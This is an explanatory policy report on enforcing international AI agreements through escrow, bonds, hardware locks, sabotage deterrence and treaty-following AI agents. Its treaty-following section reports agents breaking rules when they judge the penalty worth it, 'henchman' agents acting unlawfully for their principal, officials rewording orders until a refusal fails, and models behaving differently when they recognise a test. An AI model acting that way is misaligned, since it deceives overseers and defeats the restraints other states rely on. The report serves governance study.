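In the model, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and state B doesn't know which. A puts up a deposit, and B decides whether to attack. If B doesn't attack, A gains its advantage and can either exploit it and lose the deposit, or leave B alone and recover the deposit. An aggressive A leaves B alone only if the deposit is at least as large as its gain from dominance. This is the condition pB > G when detection is certain.

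A could not demonstrate good intentions just by spending a lot of money, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war and would willingly spend as much. Whether A loses the money has to depend on what it does later.

Choosing when to return A's deposit is hard. If the escrow agent returns it on a fixed date, an aggressive state can wait and attack the day after. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that its owner can use without ever taking it back. For example, the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it has little control over and run its programs on them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, the agent could return the deposit a set number of years after American AI reached some milestone, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

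Keeping chips abroad is the more practical of these suggestions, because the United States would lose little by keeping its promise. But the host would have to resist American pressure for as long as the arrangement lasted, and Qatar's treatment of Iran's money is a discouraging precedent. The United States would also have to keep replacing the chips as they became obsolete, much as Iran had to keep refilling the Security Account.

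Setting the size of the deposit is a harder problem, because if advanced AI makes its owner enormously rich, a sum that would be crippling to lose today may seem trivial when the promise comes due. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. Artefacts would also tempt their holder less than cash would, which is what Williamson wanted in a hostage. But a government ready to conquer its rivals seems unlikely to stop for fear of losing them.

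The winner might also use its new power to take the deposit by force. To prevent this, the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival. The attacker would then have to overwhelm the rival and capture the deposit at the same moment. If it had a 90% chance of overwhelming the rival and an independent 50% chance of capturing the deposit, it would have only a 45% chance of doing both. This helps only if the deposit is large enough that losing it would make the attack unprofitable. Otherwise, the attacker can ignore the escrow and concentrate on the rival.

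### Automatic degradation

Patell and Guest also describe automatic degradation, which needs no outside holder. It would lock or gradually disable some of the United States' own key assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, if there were credible evidence that the country had carried out a first strike. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres.

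They compare this to snapback, which the Security Council could stop by passing a resolution. If somebody could also stop the degradation, a state with overwhelming power might force them to stop it. If nobody could, a false alarm might disable the defences of a country that had attacked no one, so an enemy would have an obvious motive to forge the evidence. Locking the assets for a limited time would make a false alarm less disastrous, but it would also reduce the penalty for a real attack.

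The United States could build new AI systems without the device. Patell and Guest note that this would be expensive, and speculate that it could also trigger the device, so that anyone caught building an unlocked system would lose the locked ones. A penalty that took effect over several weeks would also come too late if a state won within hours by striking first.

Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. They are more hopeful about modest measures, because a rival will probably be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would abuse it. Suppose a rival puts these chances at 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the one before. It then sees a 10% chance of being conquered. If it considers conquest 12.5 times as bad as a preventive war, it will attack when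 that chance is above 8%. A deposit that lowered the third chance to 30% would reduce the rival's estimate to 6% and so prevent the war. A deposit far smaller than the gain from dominance could do this if it persuaded the rival that some future American leaders would hesitate to abuse their advantage.

Those leaders may be very different from the ones who made the promise. A deposit has to restrain whoever is in office when the advantage arrives, including people whose ambitions grow as it gets closer.

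### When does cheating pay?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study an earlier decision, whether to race for the advantage at all. In their model, two major powers have agreed to restrict AI development, and each can keep the agreement or break it in secret. Once one side detects a breach, it starts racing too. The model has these quantities:

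- Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race. If it is 2, a government values winning twice as highly as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI systems.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the side that cheats first wins, provided there is no catastrophe.
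- Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe.

A cheater gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe, with probability 1 − P(doom), and the cheater then wins it, with probability P(W|D). Multiplying these by the value of winning gives the expected value of cheating, and cooperation holds if that is less than the 1 that each side already has:

**U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1**

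Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a reasonable value for U(W). A government that cared only about keeping its present position would put it near 1, while one that valued every extra unit of territory and resources equally would put it between 2 and 10. They set P(doom) at 0.1, drawing on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and Aarne and Petrie assume the risk is higher without coordination.

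With these figures, the condition becomes 1.5 × 0.9 × P(W|D) < 1, so cooperation holds if P(W|D) is below 0.74. A government would cheat only if it expected odds of winning of almost three to one or better. Aarne and Petrie think that good monitoring could keep the odds well below that. Root (2026) uses a different game model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and also finds that shared risks of catastrophe could create conditions for cooperation.

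Aarne and Petrie also state, mistakenly, that if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), cooperation is stable however likely the cheater is to win. A cheater who is certain to win expects U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), which is less than 1 only if P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W). The two formulas agree when U(W) is 2 and diverge above that. When U(W) is 5, their statement requires a risk of catastrophe above 20%, but their own inequality requires one above 80%. At a risk of 30%, a cheater with an even chance of winning would expect 5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.75, which is above 1, and so would cheat. The mistake doesn't affect their main example, but when the prize is large, it makes agreements look much safer than they are.

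Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than extinction also favours cooperation. If losing the race is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on P(W|D) in their main example falls from 0.74 to about 0.68.

Suspicion can break an agreement even when the condition holds. If P(W|D) is 0.6, North gets 0.81 by cheating first and 1 if both sides comply. But if East has already started cheating, North gets only 0.54 by complying until it finds out. If both cheat at once and have equal chances, each gets 0.675. North should keep the agreement unless it thinks there is more than a 58% chance that East is cheating. If slower detection raises P(W|D) to 0.7, which is still below the limit, this threshold drops to 17%.

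A country that is already far ahead may not want to join. Pimpale argues that the leader has no incentive to sign a treaty from which only the other side gains. With an 80% chance of winning and the same values as before, the leader's expected value from racing would be 1.08. Aarne and Petrie answer that the country behind could offer concessions. In this case, they would have to make the agreement at least 8% more valuable to the leader.

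### Adding a bond

The model has no bond, but we can add one and calculate how large it would have to be. Let b be the size of the bond, in units where everything a party has under the agreement is worth 1. A party that keeps the agreement gets its bond back, so cooperation is still worth 1.

Suppose U(W) is 5, P(doom) is 0.1 and P(W|D) is 0.6. Cheating is then worth 5 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 2.7. Suppose first that a cheater loses its bond whether it wins or loses the race, and that the bond makes no difference in a catastrophe, when it would be worthless anyway. The expected loss is 0.9b, and it has to cover the 1.7 that the cheater expects to gain:

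**b > 1.7/0.9 ≈ 1.9**

If a winner can take its bond back, only a cheater that loses the race forfeits it. That happens with probability 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, so

**b > 1.7/0.36 ≈ 4.7**

Neither bond is possible, because a party can't deposit 1.9 times everything it has, let alone 4.7 times. If it deposited everything and could never recover the deposit after a breach, cheating would still be worth 2.7 − 0.9 = 1.8. This calculation overstates the bond's deterrent effect, because it counts the deposit as an extra loss to a defeated state that has already lost everything.

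The economist Steven Shavell described the same difficulty in private law in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets owns a tank that has a one in ten chance of leaking and doing $100 million of damage. A $3 million repair would prevent an expected $10 million of harm. But the company can't pay more than the $10 million it owns, so its expected liability is only $1 million, and it doesn't make the repair. Raising the legal penalty doesn't change this, because the company has no more to lose. A state gambling on world domination also can't lose more than it has, so beyond that point a larger penalty won't deter it either.

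A smaller prize makes a bond feasible. This table keeps P(doom) at 0.1 and P(W|D) at 0.6, and changes only the value of winning.

| U(W) | Expected value of cheating | Bond needed if a cheater always loses it | Bond needed if a winner recovers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.81 | None | None |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 | 1.35 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 0.69 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.70 | 1.89 | 4.72 |

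When U(W) is 2, a bond of 9% of everything the party has is enough, provided that a winner can't recover it. For a country whose wealth is five times its yearly income, that is still 45% of a year's income. The Russian reserves frozen in 2022 were roughly a sixth of Russia's yearly income. In this example, a bond on that scale would change the decision only if U(W) were between about 1.85 and 1.9. Below that range the party would comply without a bond, and above it the bond would be too small.

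Better monitoring does more than a larger deposit, because a cheater who is caught quickly gains no head start. When the value of winning, U(W), is 2.5, reducing the cheater's chance of winning, P(W|D), from 0.6 to 0.5 cuts the necessary bond from 0.39 to 0.14. Regulators often treat judgment-proof companies similarly, inspecting their tanks instead of relying on the threat of a lawsuit. But when U(W) is 5, even instant detection, which reduces the cheater's chance to 0.5, would still require a bond of 1.4. No feasible combination of monitoring and money would be enough unless the parties expected a much greater risk of catastrophe or came to value winning less.

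### Why automatic rules may be less stable

Aarne and Petrie expect a verification-based agreement, in which devices only prove compliance, to be more stable than a ruleset-based one, in which chips refuse to run forbidden computations. They expect this even though a ruleset would seem to leave a cheater no chance of getting ahead.

Suppose North secretly starts a forbidden training run. Under a verification-based agreement, East's devices don't restrict its chips, so East can start its own run as soon as it detects the breach. North's head start is short, and P(W|D) stays close to one half.

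Under a ruleset-based agreement, North must first bypass the locks. If it succeeds, its own chips are unrestricted while East's are still bound by the rules, and East may need a long time to disable its locks. North could prolong East's disadvantage by refusing to sign any change to the rules. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, an advantage that raises P(W|D) from 0.55 to 0.85 raises the value of cheating from 0.74 to 1.15, which is enough to make it worthwhile.

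If North has to get around the locks by opening each enclosure by hand, it can free only a few chips at a time, and inspectors may notice. A software flaw could let it free a huge number at once. Aarne and Petrie can't rule out such a flaw, and states that fear one may refuse to sign.

Aarne and Petrie allow one exception. If a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone had time to respond, East's freedom to retaliate would be useless, and only rules that blocked the computation beforehand would help. With monitoring in almost real time, the state might have to finish the decisive action within hours, which they did not find plausible in April 2025. AI systems that speed up AI research make the exception more important, because they shorten the time a small lead takes to become a large one.

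If an agreement based on verification collapsed, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could turn them all to forbidden work at once. In the model, this extra danger deters cheating by raising P(doom), but it also makes the result much worse if somebody cheats anyway. A ruleset-based agreement would collapse more slowly, because a state that wanted to leave openly would have to make or buy new chips without locks.

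### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect treaties to fail unless they are backed by force. Armed forces want the capabilities that a treaty would ban, and without reliable verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to gain a monopoly on power through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating forms of sabotage, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or the factories that supply their chips.

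One clear advantage of sabotage over a bond is that it can stop a project before anyone wins. The penalty then doesn't have to match the prize, because the cheater never wins it, and no one has to hold a deposit that the winner might seize.

To deter cheating, sabotage must still leave the cheater worse off than before. In the case where cheating is worth 2.7, suppose rivals sabotage a project with probability s. If sabotage only returned the cheater to its starting value of 1, trying would always be worthwhile, because the cheater might succeed and could lose nothing. If sabotage left the cheater with 0.8, the expected value of trying would be 2.7 − 1.9s, and rivals would have to succeed about nine times in ten to deter it.

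According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MAIM is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them, though states could increase both. Pimpale adds that sabotage has to come early, since destroying a data centre achieves little once the dangerous AI exists. A small, well-hidden project would therefore be as much of a problem for saboteurs as for treaty inspectors.

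*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it, is likely to be temporary, and risks escalation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the first objection some support. It predicts that China will follow American AI projects closely and competently, but notes that more of China's influential figures than America's seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to threaten war over it, so its rival has no reason to fear such a threat.

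Escalation is the most serious of these objections. A state that bombs a nuclear power's data centre is gambling that the response will be limited. MAIM can deter cheating when the stakes are too high for any affordable bond to do so, but it risks causing the war that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Aarne and Petrie describe a version that uses hardware locks instead of bombs. Each bloc's chips would need regular licences from the other, so either could disable much of its rival's computing power by withholding them. The bloc that was behind could use this to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Both sides would have to install the locks while each still had something to fear from the other, because a country that already expected to win would have little reason to let its rival switch off its chips.

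## Can AI systems be built to refuse orders that break a treaty?

Withholding a licence can shut down a rival's chips, but it does little to control how a government uses chips that are running. If North promised never to attack East's power grid, no escrow account or operation counter would block an order to attack. The order would fail only if the recipient refused to carry it out, as soldiers and officials sometimes do. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose building the same refusal into AI agents, systems that can plan and act through a computer with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would carry out its principal's instructions (here, those of the government that deploys it) unless doing so would breach a designated treaty.

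### Henchmen and law-followers

The proposal extends an idea about domestic law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) contrast a loyal "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its principal whenever it expects to get away with it, with an AI that is also loyal but refuses to break it. They think the case for law-following AI is strongest in government, where legal immunities weaken the threat of a lawsuit. They would require agents to pass a test before a government could deploy them.

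Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating laws into code, which is also how a smart contract works. O'Keefe and colleagues rely instead on language models' ability to read laws as written. That ability has improved quickly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that in 2022 GPT-3.5 got at most a B in law school exams, while o3, a later OpenAI model, received several A+ grades.

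A state that uses AI henchmen, agents willing to break a treaty to serve it, will find it harder to make credible promises to other states. Suppose North intends to leave East's grid alone, but one of its agents attacks the grid because it calculates that North would benefit. East can't tell whether North ordered the attack and may assume it did. Governments would also find it easier to cheat through such agents, which have no careers to protect and are less likely than people to leak. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than humans did.

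Like a hardware lock, a refusal prevents the gain (G in the condition pB > G) instead of punishing it afterwards. But refusals could cover far more kinds of conduct, including cyberattacks, support for coups and the use of weapons. The American company Scale AI has already marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on data that includes the laws of war.

However, the restraint covers only what AI agents do. North could still give the forbidden order to human hackers or pilots. Such a treaty would therefore achieve little while people do most of a government's work, but it would achieve more as governments come to depend on agents.

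### From the treaty text to a refusal

Developers could train a model on the treaty or have the agent consult the text while it works. The second method makes amendments easier, and it has become more practical because the longest text a model can take in at once has grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest negotiators could write much more detailed treaties than usual, with separate obligations for individual military bases or undersea cables, and rules that apply only if a particular technology appears.

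Suppose the treaty forbids cyberattacks on "critical civilian infrastructure", and a commander in North orders an agent to disable the computers at a port in East that handles both food and military cargo. On the procedure that Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch, the agent would reason roughly as follows:

1. It notices that the order might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant article and works out the plausible ways to read it.
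3. If the text does not settle the question, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the attack is to be a breach, and compares that with the level of legal risk that the treaty accepts.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another plan.

The agent would refuse an order if it estimated a 40% risk of a breach and the treaty allowed only 10%. A lower limit would prevent more breaches but also block more lawful orders. The workshop report warns that a weapon that wrongly refused to engage a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it. The laws of war are especially hard to apply because they require commanders to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage, which nobody has reduced to a formula. A ban on attacking power stations on a published list would leave far fewer doubtful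 cases.

Going through all five steps before every action would be slow and expensive. Agents could reserve the full analysis for orders that look doubtful, much as people consult a lawyer only when they suspect a problem. Or they could reuse the stored reasoning of other agents that had faced similar cases.

### Whose reading counts

By default, an agent would apply the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). These require an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, give its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and consider how the parties have applied it since they signed it.

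A dishonest state could exploit this last rule by flooding the internet with false accounts of what governments had done. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to the Pravda network, a collection of websites and social media accounts that has published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. Treaty-following agents could reduce the danger by accepting only authenticated records.

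A clever agent might also reason that the treaty binds only states and so does not apply to it. The parties could close this loophole with a clause that names the agents covered.

Bias is harder to remove. Government lawyers often choose whichever defensible reading suits their client, and Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests entirely. North's agents and East's might then apply the same words differently. The parties may be able to tolerate small differences. For larger ones, they could set up a tribunal whose rulings guide every agent, and it could rule on hypothetical cases in advance. In domestic law, O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, while forbidding the agent to count the chance that it could bribe the judge or hide the evidence.

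### How reliably agents follow rules

A model that can explain a law may still break it. *ScrapeBench* (November 2026) still called it "an open empirical question" whether agents obey legal limits on copying data from websites. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents would break EU law while handling innocent requests, using 600 categories of request across six areas of law. It found that current training methods fall short of the legal reliability that trustworthy agents would need.

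Instructions greatly affect whether AI agents comply with the law. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) gave agents realistic commercial tasks. When users told them to disregard the law, models with openly published weights chose copyrighted material much more often, while proprietary models were less affected. Explicit instructions to comply greatly reduced violations in every model family, but people given such instructions still did better than any model tested.

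Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested 12 models as purchasing assistants for companies. Under identical conditions, the compliance rates of the most and least compliant models were 46 percentage points apart. Putting the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, was not enough to make an agent comply. Stating the penalty could even encourage violations, because some models judged that breaking the rule was worth the penalty. An agent that reasons this way applies pB > G on its principal's behalf, which makes it a henchman. Maas and Olasunkanmi want the agent to consider only whether an action is lawful, so negotiators might have to keep the list of sanctions out of the text that agents read.

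Nobody had trained these models to follow one particular treaty, and dedicated training would probably improve the results. But a treaty is also a harder test, because the government giving the orders may be trying to defeat the restraint. Suppose an agent refuses a forbidden order 99 times in 100, and officials reword the order and try again 100 times. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

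**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

Even an agent that refused 999 times in 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of complying at least once in 100 independent requests. Officials could also divide the work, with one agent mapping the port's network, another writing the software and a third delivering it. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent could conclude that its own part was lawful, even if all of them recognised that the combined result was unlawful.

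Reading an agent's written reasoning may not reveal the problem. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe how to identify a rule of customary international law, but had not used that method to reach their own answers. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that rival states may not need to understand an agent's reasoning if they can test its conclusions until both are satisfied. People assess human judges similarly, by whether their rulings are consistent. But Maas and Olasunkanmi also cite evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, which weakens the comparison. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the domestic proposal, finding that the legal part is workable but that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can make compliance last.

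### Checking what a rival has deployed

North would hold the weights of its own agents and could retrain them after East had approved them. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. The studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024 and concern ordinary safety training, but Maas and Olasunkanmi also accept that lasting restraints need more research. East would therefore have to check the copies North was running.

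Inspectors could confirm that the weights in a data centre matched the approved version. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgments with those of an independent agent. Monitoring a data centre's energy use might reveal long computations that did not appear in the agents' written reasoning. For software inspections, Maas and Olasunkanmi point to the secure facilities where companies already let foreign governments examine source code.

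A determined state could defeat many of these checks unless the chips were tamper-resistant. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that would run only certified agents, which would make the restraint depend on a hardware lock. Government agents could also refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a certificate. This would pressure companies that wanted government business, but not a military unit working alone.

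Undisclosed systems are the most serious gap. Maas and Olasunkanmi think many states would struggle to hide data centres from espionage, chip tracking and analysis of the electricity grid. That is plausible for large sites, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A small hidden cluster running a retrained copy of the approved agent might be enough for a cyberattack. A government could also use agents nominally run by a private company. The treaty could make each state responsible for every agent operating from its territory, but East would still have to trace an attack to the right country.

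Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that, under their scheme, East would have to verify what software North was running instead of what North's officials had ordered. They still expect this to require less intrusive human inspection, which matters because governments have often rejected arms control for fear of exposing military secrets.

### Foreclosure guarantees and successors

Patell and Guest discuss a more ambitious version of the idea, a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make it extremely difficult or impossible for a state to abuse a decisive strategic advantage. A deposit in escrow only makes the abuse expensive. The United States might guarantee that its AI systems lacked the capabilities needed to conquer a rival, or that they would refuse to use those capabilities even if ordered to. A treaty-following agent would offer the second kind of guarantee.

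Both are hard to provide. Dangerous capabilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. An agent that refused to take part in an attack might still help with research that led to a new weapon, which people could then use without the agent's help. Preventing this would also block much useful science.

A restrained system might also help build a successor without the restraint. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could help develop the next one only if that one will carry the same guarantee, including the duty to pass it on. But if each generation had a 95% chance of passing on the restraint intact, the chance that it survived ten generations would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. North's engineers might also build the successor with an older model or without AI help.

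Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having treaty-following models enforce the treaty on their successors. They doubt that most states would give models the necessary access and authority, which would be dangerous for a misaligned system to have. They suggest that certified servers might instead keep approved models unchanged, though this would not stop a government from training a new model elsewhere.

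Patell and Guest also worry about what would happen if the method worked. Researchers often regard the ability to change an AI system's goals as essential for preventing accidents, and a self-perpetuating restraint would, by design, suppress that ability. The same technique could also entrench bad principles, since a government that could make every future system respect its neighbours' borders could make them all loyal to the ruling party.

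Proponents of treaty-following AI can answer part of this objection by fixing only the agent's disposition to follow the treaty and leaving the treaty itself open to change. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that a tribunal could revise its rulings over time, so agents would not be bound to one fixed text. This works well for outdated rules but less well for malicious ones, because anyone who gained control of the text or the tribunal could redirect every agent at once.

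Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that the agents of 2025 were too brittle for their scheme, which they intend for more capable agents. Patell and Guest describe a step that developers could take much sooner, which is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its models to behave. Officials might find this easy to circumvent, but it would still signal that the United States valued sovereignty.

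## Who controls the locks and the accounts?

A government that can retrain its AI agents can make them obey orders they used to refuse. Escrow accounts and hardware locks have the same weakness when the party they are meant to bind controls them. If North can release its own deposit or sign new rules for its own chips, neither the escrow nor the locks give East any security.

In 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and saw allied aircraft carrying American bombs, with little more than a lone American sentry to guard them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for such weapons, which are switches that prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. Later versions lock up after a few wrong guesses. A rogue officer or a foreign soldier who seizes the weapon can't set it off. But the president can order the release of the code,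 so these locks gave the Soviet Union no protection against a deliberate American attack.

Code locks on nuclear missiles restrain officers only if the officers don't know the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that commanders had for years set the codes on Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would never delay a launch. The Air Force later denied this.

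### Tractors and chip factories

Sellers can also control the locks. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, in occupied southern Ukraine, according to CNN. Some of it travelled more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves found that somebody had locked the machines remotely. They could still sell the parts, and they reportedly looked for experts who could bypass the locks. The writer Cory Doctorow pointed out that the same remote lock could disable a tractor that a farmer had paid for.

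The machines that print advanced chips are a larger prize. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and had reassured Dutch officials that it could. An invader who expects to capture useless machines has less to gain, so the switch reduces G in the condition pB > G. The switch may not be essential, since the machines need regular servicing and spare parts from ASML. But ASML has to obey Dutch law, and the United States has repeatedly pressed the Netherlands to restrict the company's business in China, so anyone who buys a machine with a remote switch has to consider what governments might order the seller to do.

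### China's complaint about Nvidia

China raised this concern about Nvidia in the summer of 2025. That spring Representative Bill Foster had told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking exported chips was already built into Nvidia's products. He planned a bill that would also stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to sell in China under American export limits. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. In its statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It did not publish technical evidence that the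 H20 contained a remote off switch.

Nvidia denied having any backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted that a few days later the company published a longer reply in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In it, Nvidia assured customers that its chips had no kill switch and urged American policymakers not to require one. It argued that a built-in switch would give hackers a single point of failure to exploit in chips that run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a customer's car.

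Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls, but the government would keep copies of the keys in escrow so that it could listen in. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and few people wanted to buy a phone that the government could tap. The plan split each key between two agencies so that neither could use it alone, but both agencies belonged to the US government, so the split did not protect foreign customers from the United States.

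The company had a commercial reason to reject kill switches, since it wanted to keep selling to China. Its argument is still good against a secret switch under one government's control, but weaker against a lock that the buyer knows about, outside experts can inspect and several rival states control together.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that would let customers monitor their chips. It described the service as optional and "read-only", meaning it could not change how a chip worked. Nvidia also told Reuters that no feature allowed the company or "a remote actor" to disable its chips, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, sends data from the customer's machines to a cloud service, and Nvidia's attestation service checks the chips.

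Nvidia made this tool compulsory for many foreign cloud companies on 30 November 2026. The US Commerce Department uses the tool's records in its audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully".

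Within a year, Fleet Intelligence went from an optional monitoring service to a condition for some foreign customers, and its records help the American government enforce its export rules. It doesn't provide a kill switch, and none of this shows that the H20 had one. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Nvidia's assurances described its policy in 2025, and that Washington could change that policy.

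### Why a key looks like a weapon

To enforce an agreement alone, North would need the power to disable East's chips after a breach. It could also use that power at the start of a war, when East needed its computers most. North could promise to use it only in response to a breach, but East would have no more reason to believe this than any other promise from a rival.

Suppose the agreement is worth $50 billion a year to East, and a sudden shutdown would cost it $1 trillion. If East thinks the chance of an unjustified shutdown is above 5% a year, it should refuse the lock even if it never intends to cheat.

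A hidden flaw in the design could be as dangerous as a key. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, the component that applies the rules to a chip. The device would run only if both processors gave the same result, so a backdoor in one could no longer let forbidden work through. This might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10%.

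However, if the device locks whenever its processors disagree, either bloc could disable it by secretly building its own processor to give a wrong answer on command. Another of Aarne and Petrie's options, a single open design that both blocs develop together, would prevent this unless their engineers missed a backdoor.

### Who has to sign

Even a trustworthy device needs somebody to update its rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic proposal, a chip would accept new rules only if every member of a small group of major states or blocs had signed them. During assembly, the manufacturer would load each chip with the members' public keys, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them.

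No approver could then impose a rule on another. But the approver most willing to take risks would decide how strict the rules could be, and negotiations would be slow in a field that changes quickly. Smaller states would also have little reason to join unless they got a say, perhaps by sharing one approver's vote.

The alternative is to require k signatures out of n. Suppose five states have one vote each and an update needs four signatures. If one state refuses, the other four can still pass the update. If two refuse, only three signatures are left and the update fails. Blocking an update therefore takes

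**n − k + 1**

votes, which is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. A state that negotiated for that many votes would think it had a veto when the others could still outvote it.

| Signatures needed from five states | States needed to block an update | Who can be outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Nobody |
| 4 | 2 | Any one state |
| 3 | 3 | Any two states |

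If four of five signatures are enough, four states could write a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by the fifth. They might do this over an unrelated political quarrel or to make the fifth state share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto. One way to provide it is to give a state a second vote, making six in total, and require five to approve an update. Two votes are then enough to block an update, so the state with two can do it alone, while any other state needs a partner.

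There is also a case for letting a large majority overrule one state, since that state may be trying to dominate the rest. Aarne and Petrie think governments might agree to this if they were unsure enough about which of them would be outvoted. That uncertainty is hard to imagine today, when it is clear which countries lead in AI.

### Rules that expire

If updates were voluntary, North could sign a stricter rule, wait for its rivals to install it and keep the old rule on its own chips. To prevent this, each update would expire and lock any chip that had not installed the next one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first updates might last only a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly.

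Expiry makes a veto much more powerful. A state that refuses to sign an update would otherwise just leave the existing rules in place, but with expiry its refusal eventually shuts down everybody's chips, so it can demand concessions as the deadline approaches. Its own chips would lock too, which makes the threat less credible. But a state that relied less on AI, or that had a large stock of older chips without locks, could hold out longer than its rivals.

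Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules while talks continue. The right number is hard to choose. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to a stricter rule, then secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some of its data centres. If an extension needed many signatures, a few states could again force a shutdown by refusing to sign. The table assumes five approvers, all of whom must sign any new rules.

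| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Fewest states that can keep them running | Fewest states that can force a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to six, so making either abuse harder makes the other easier. With five approvers, requiring three signatures is a reasonable compromise. With three approvers, requiring a majority gives less protection, because any two could refuse to extend the rules until the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage if the two states used it to insist on greater safety or a fairer share of the benefits. The two states could also use it to extort money.

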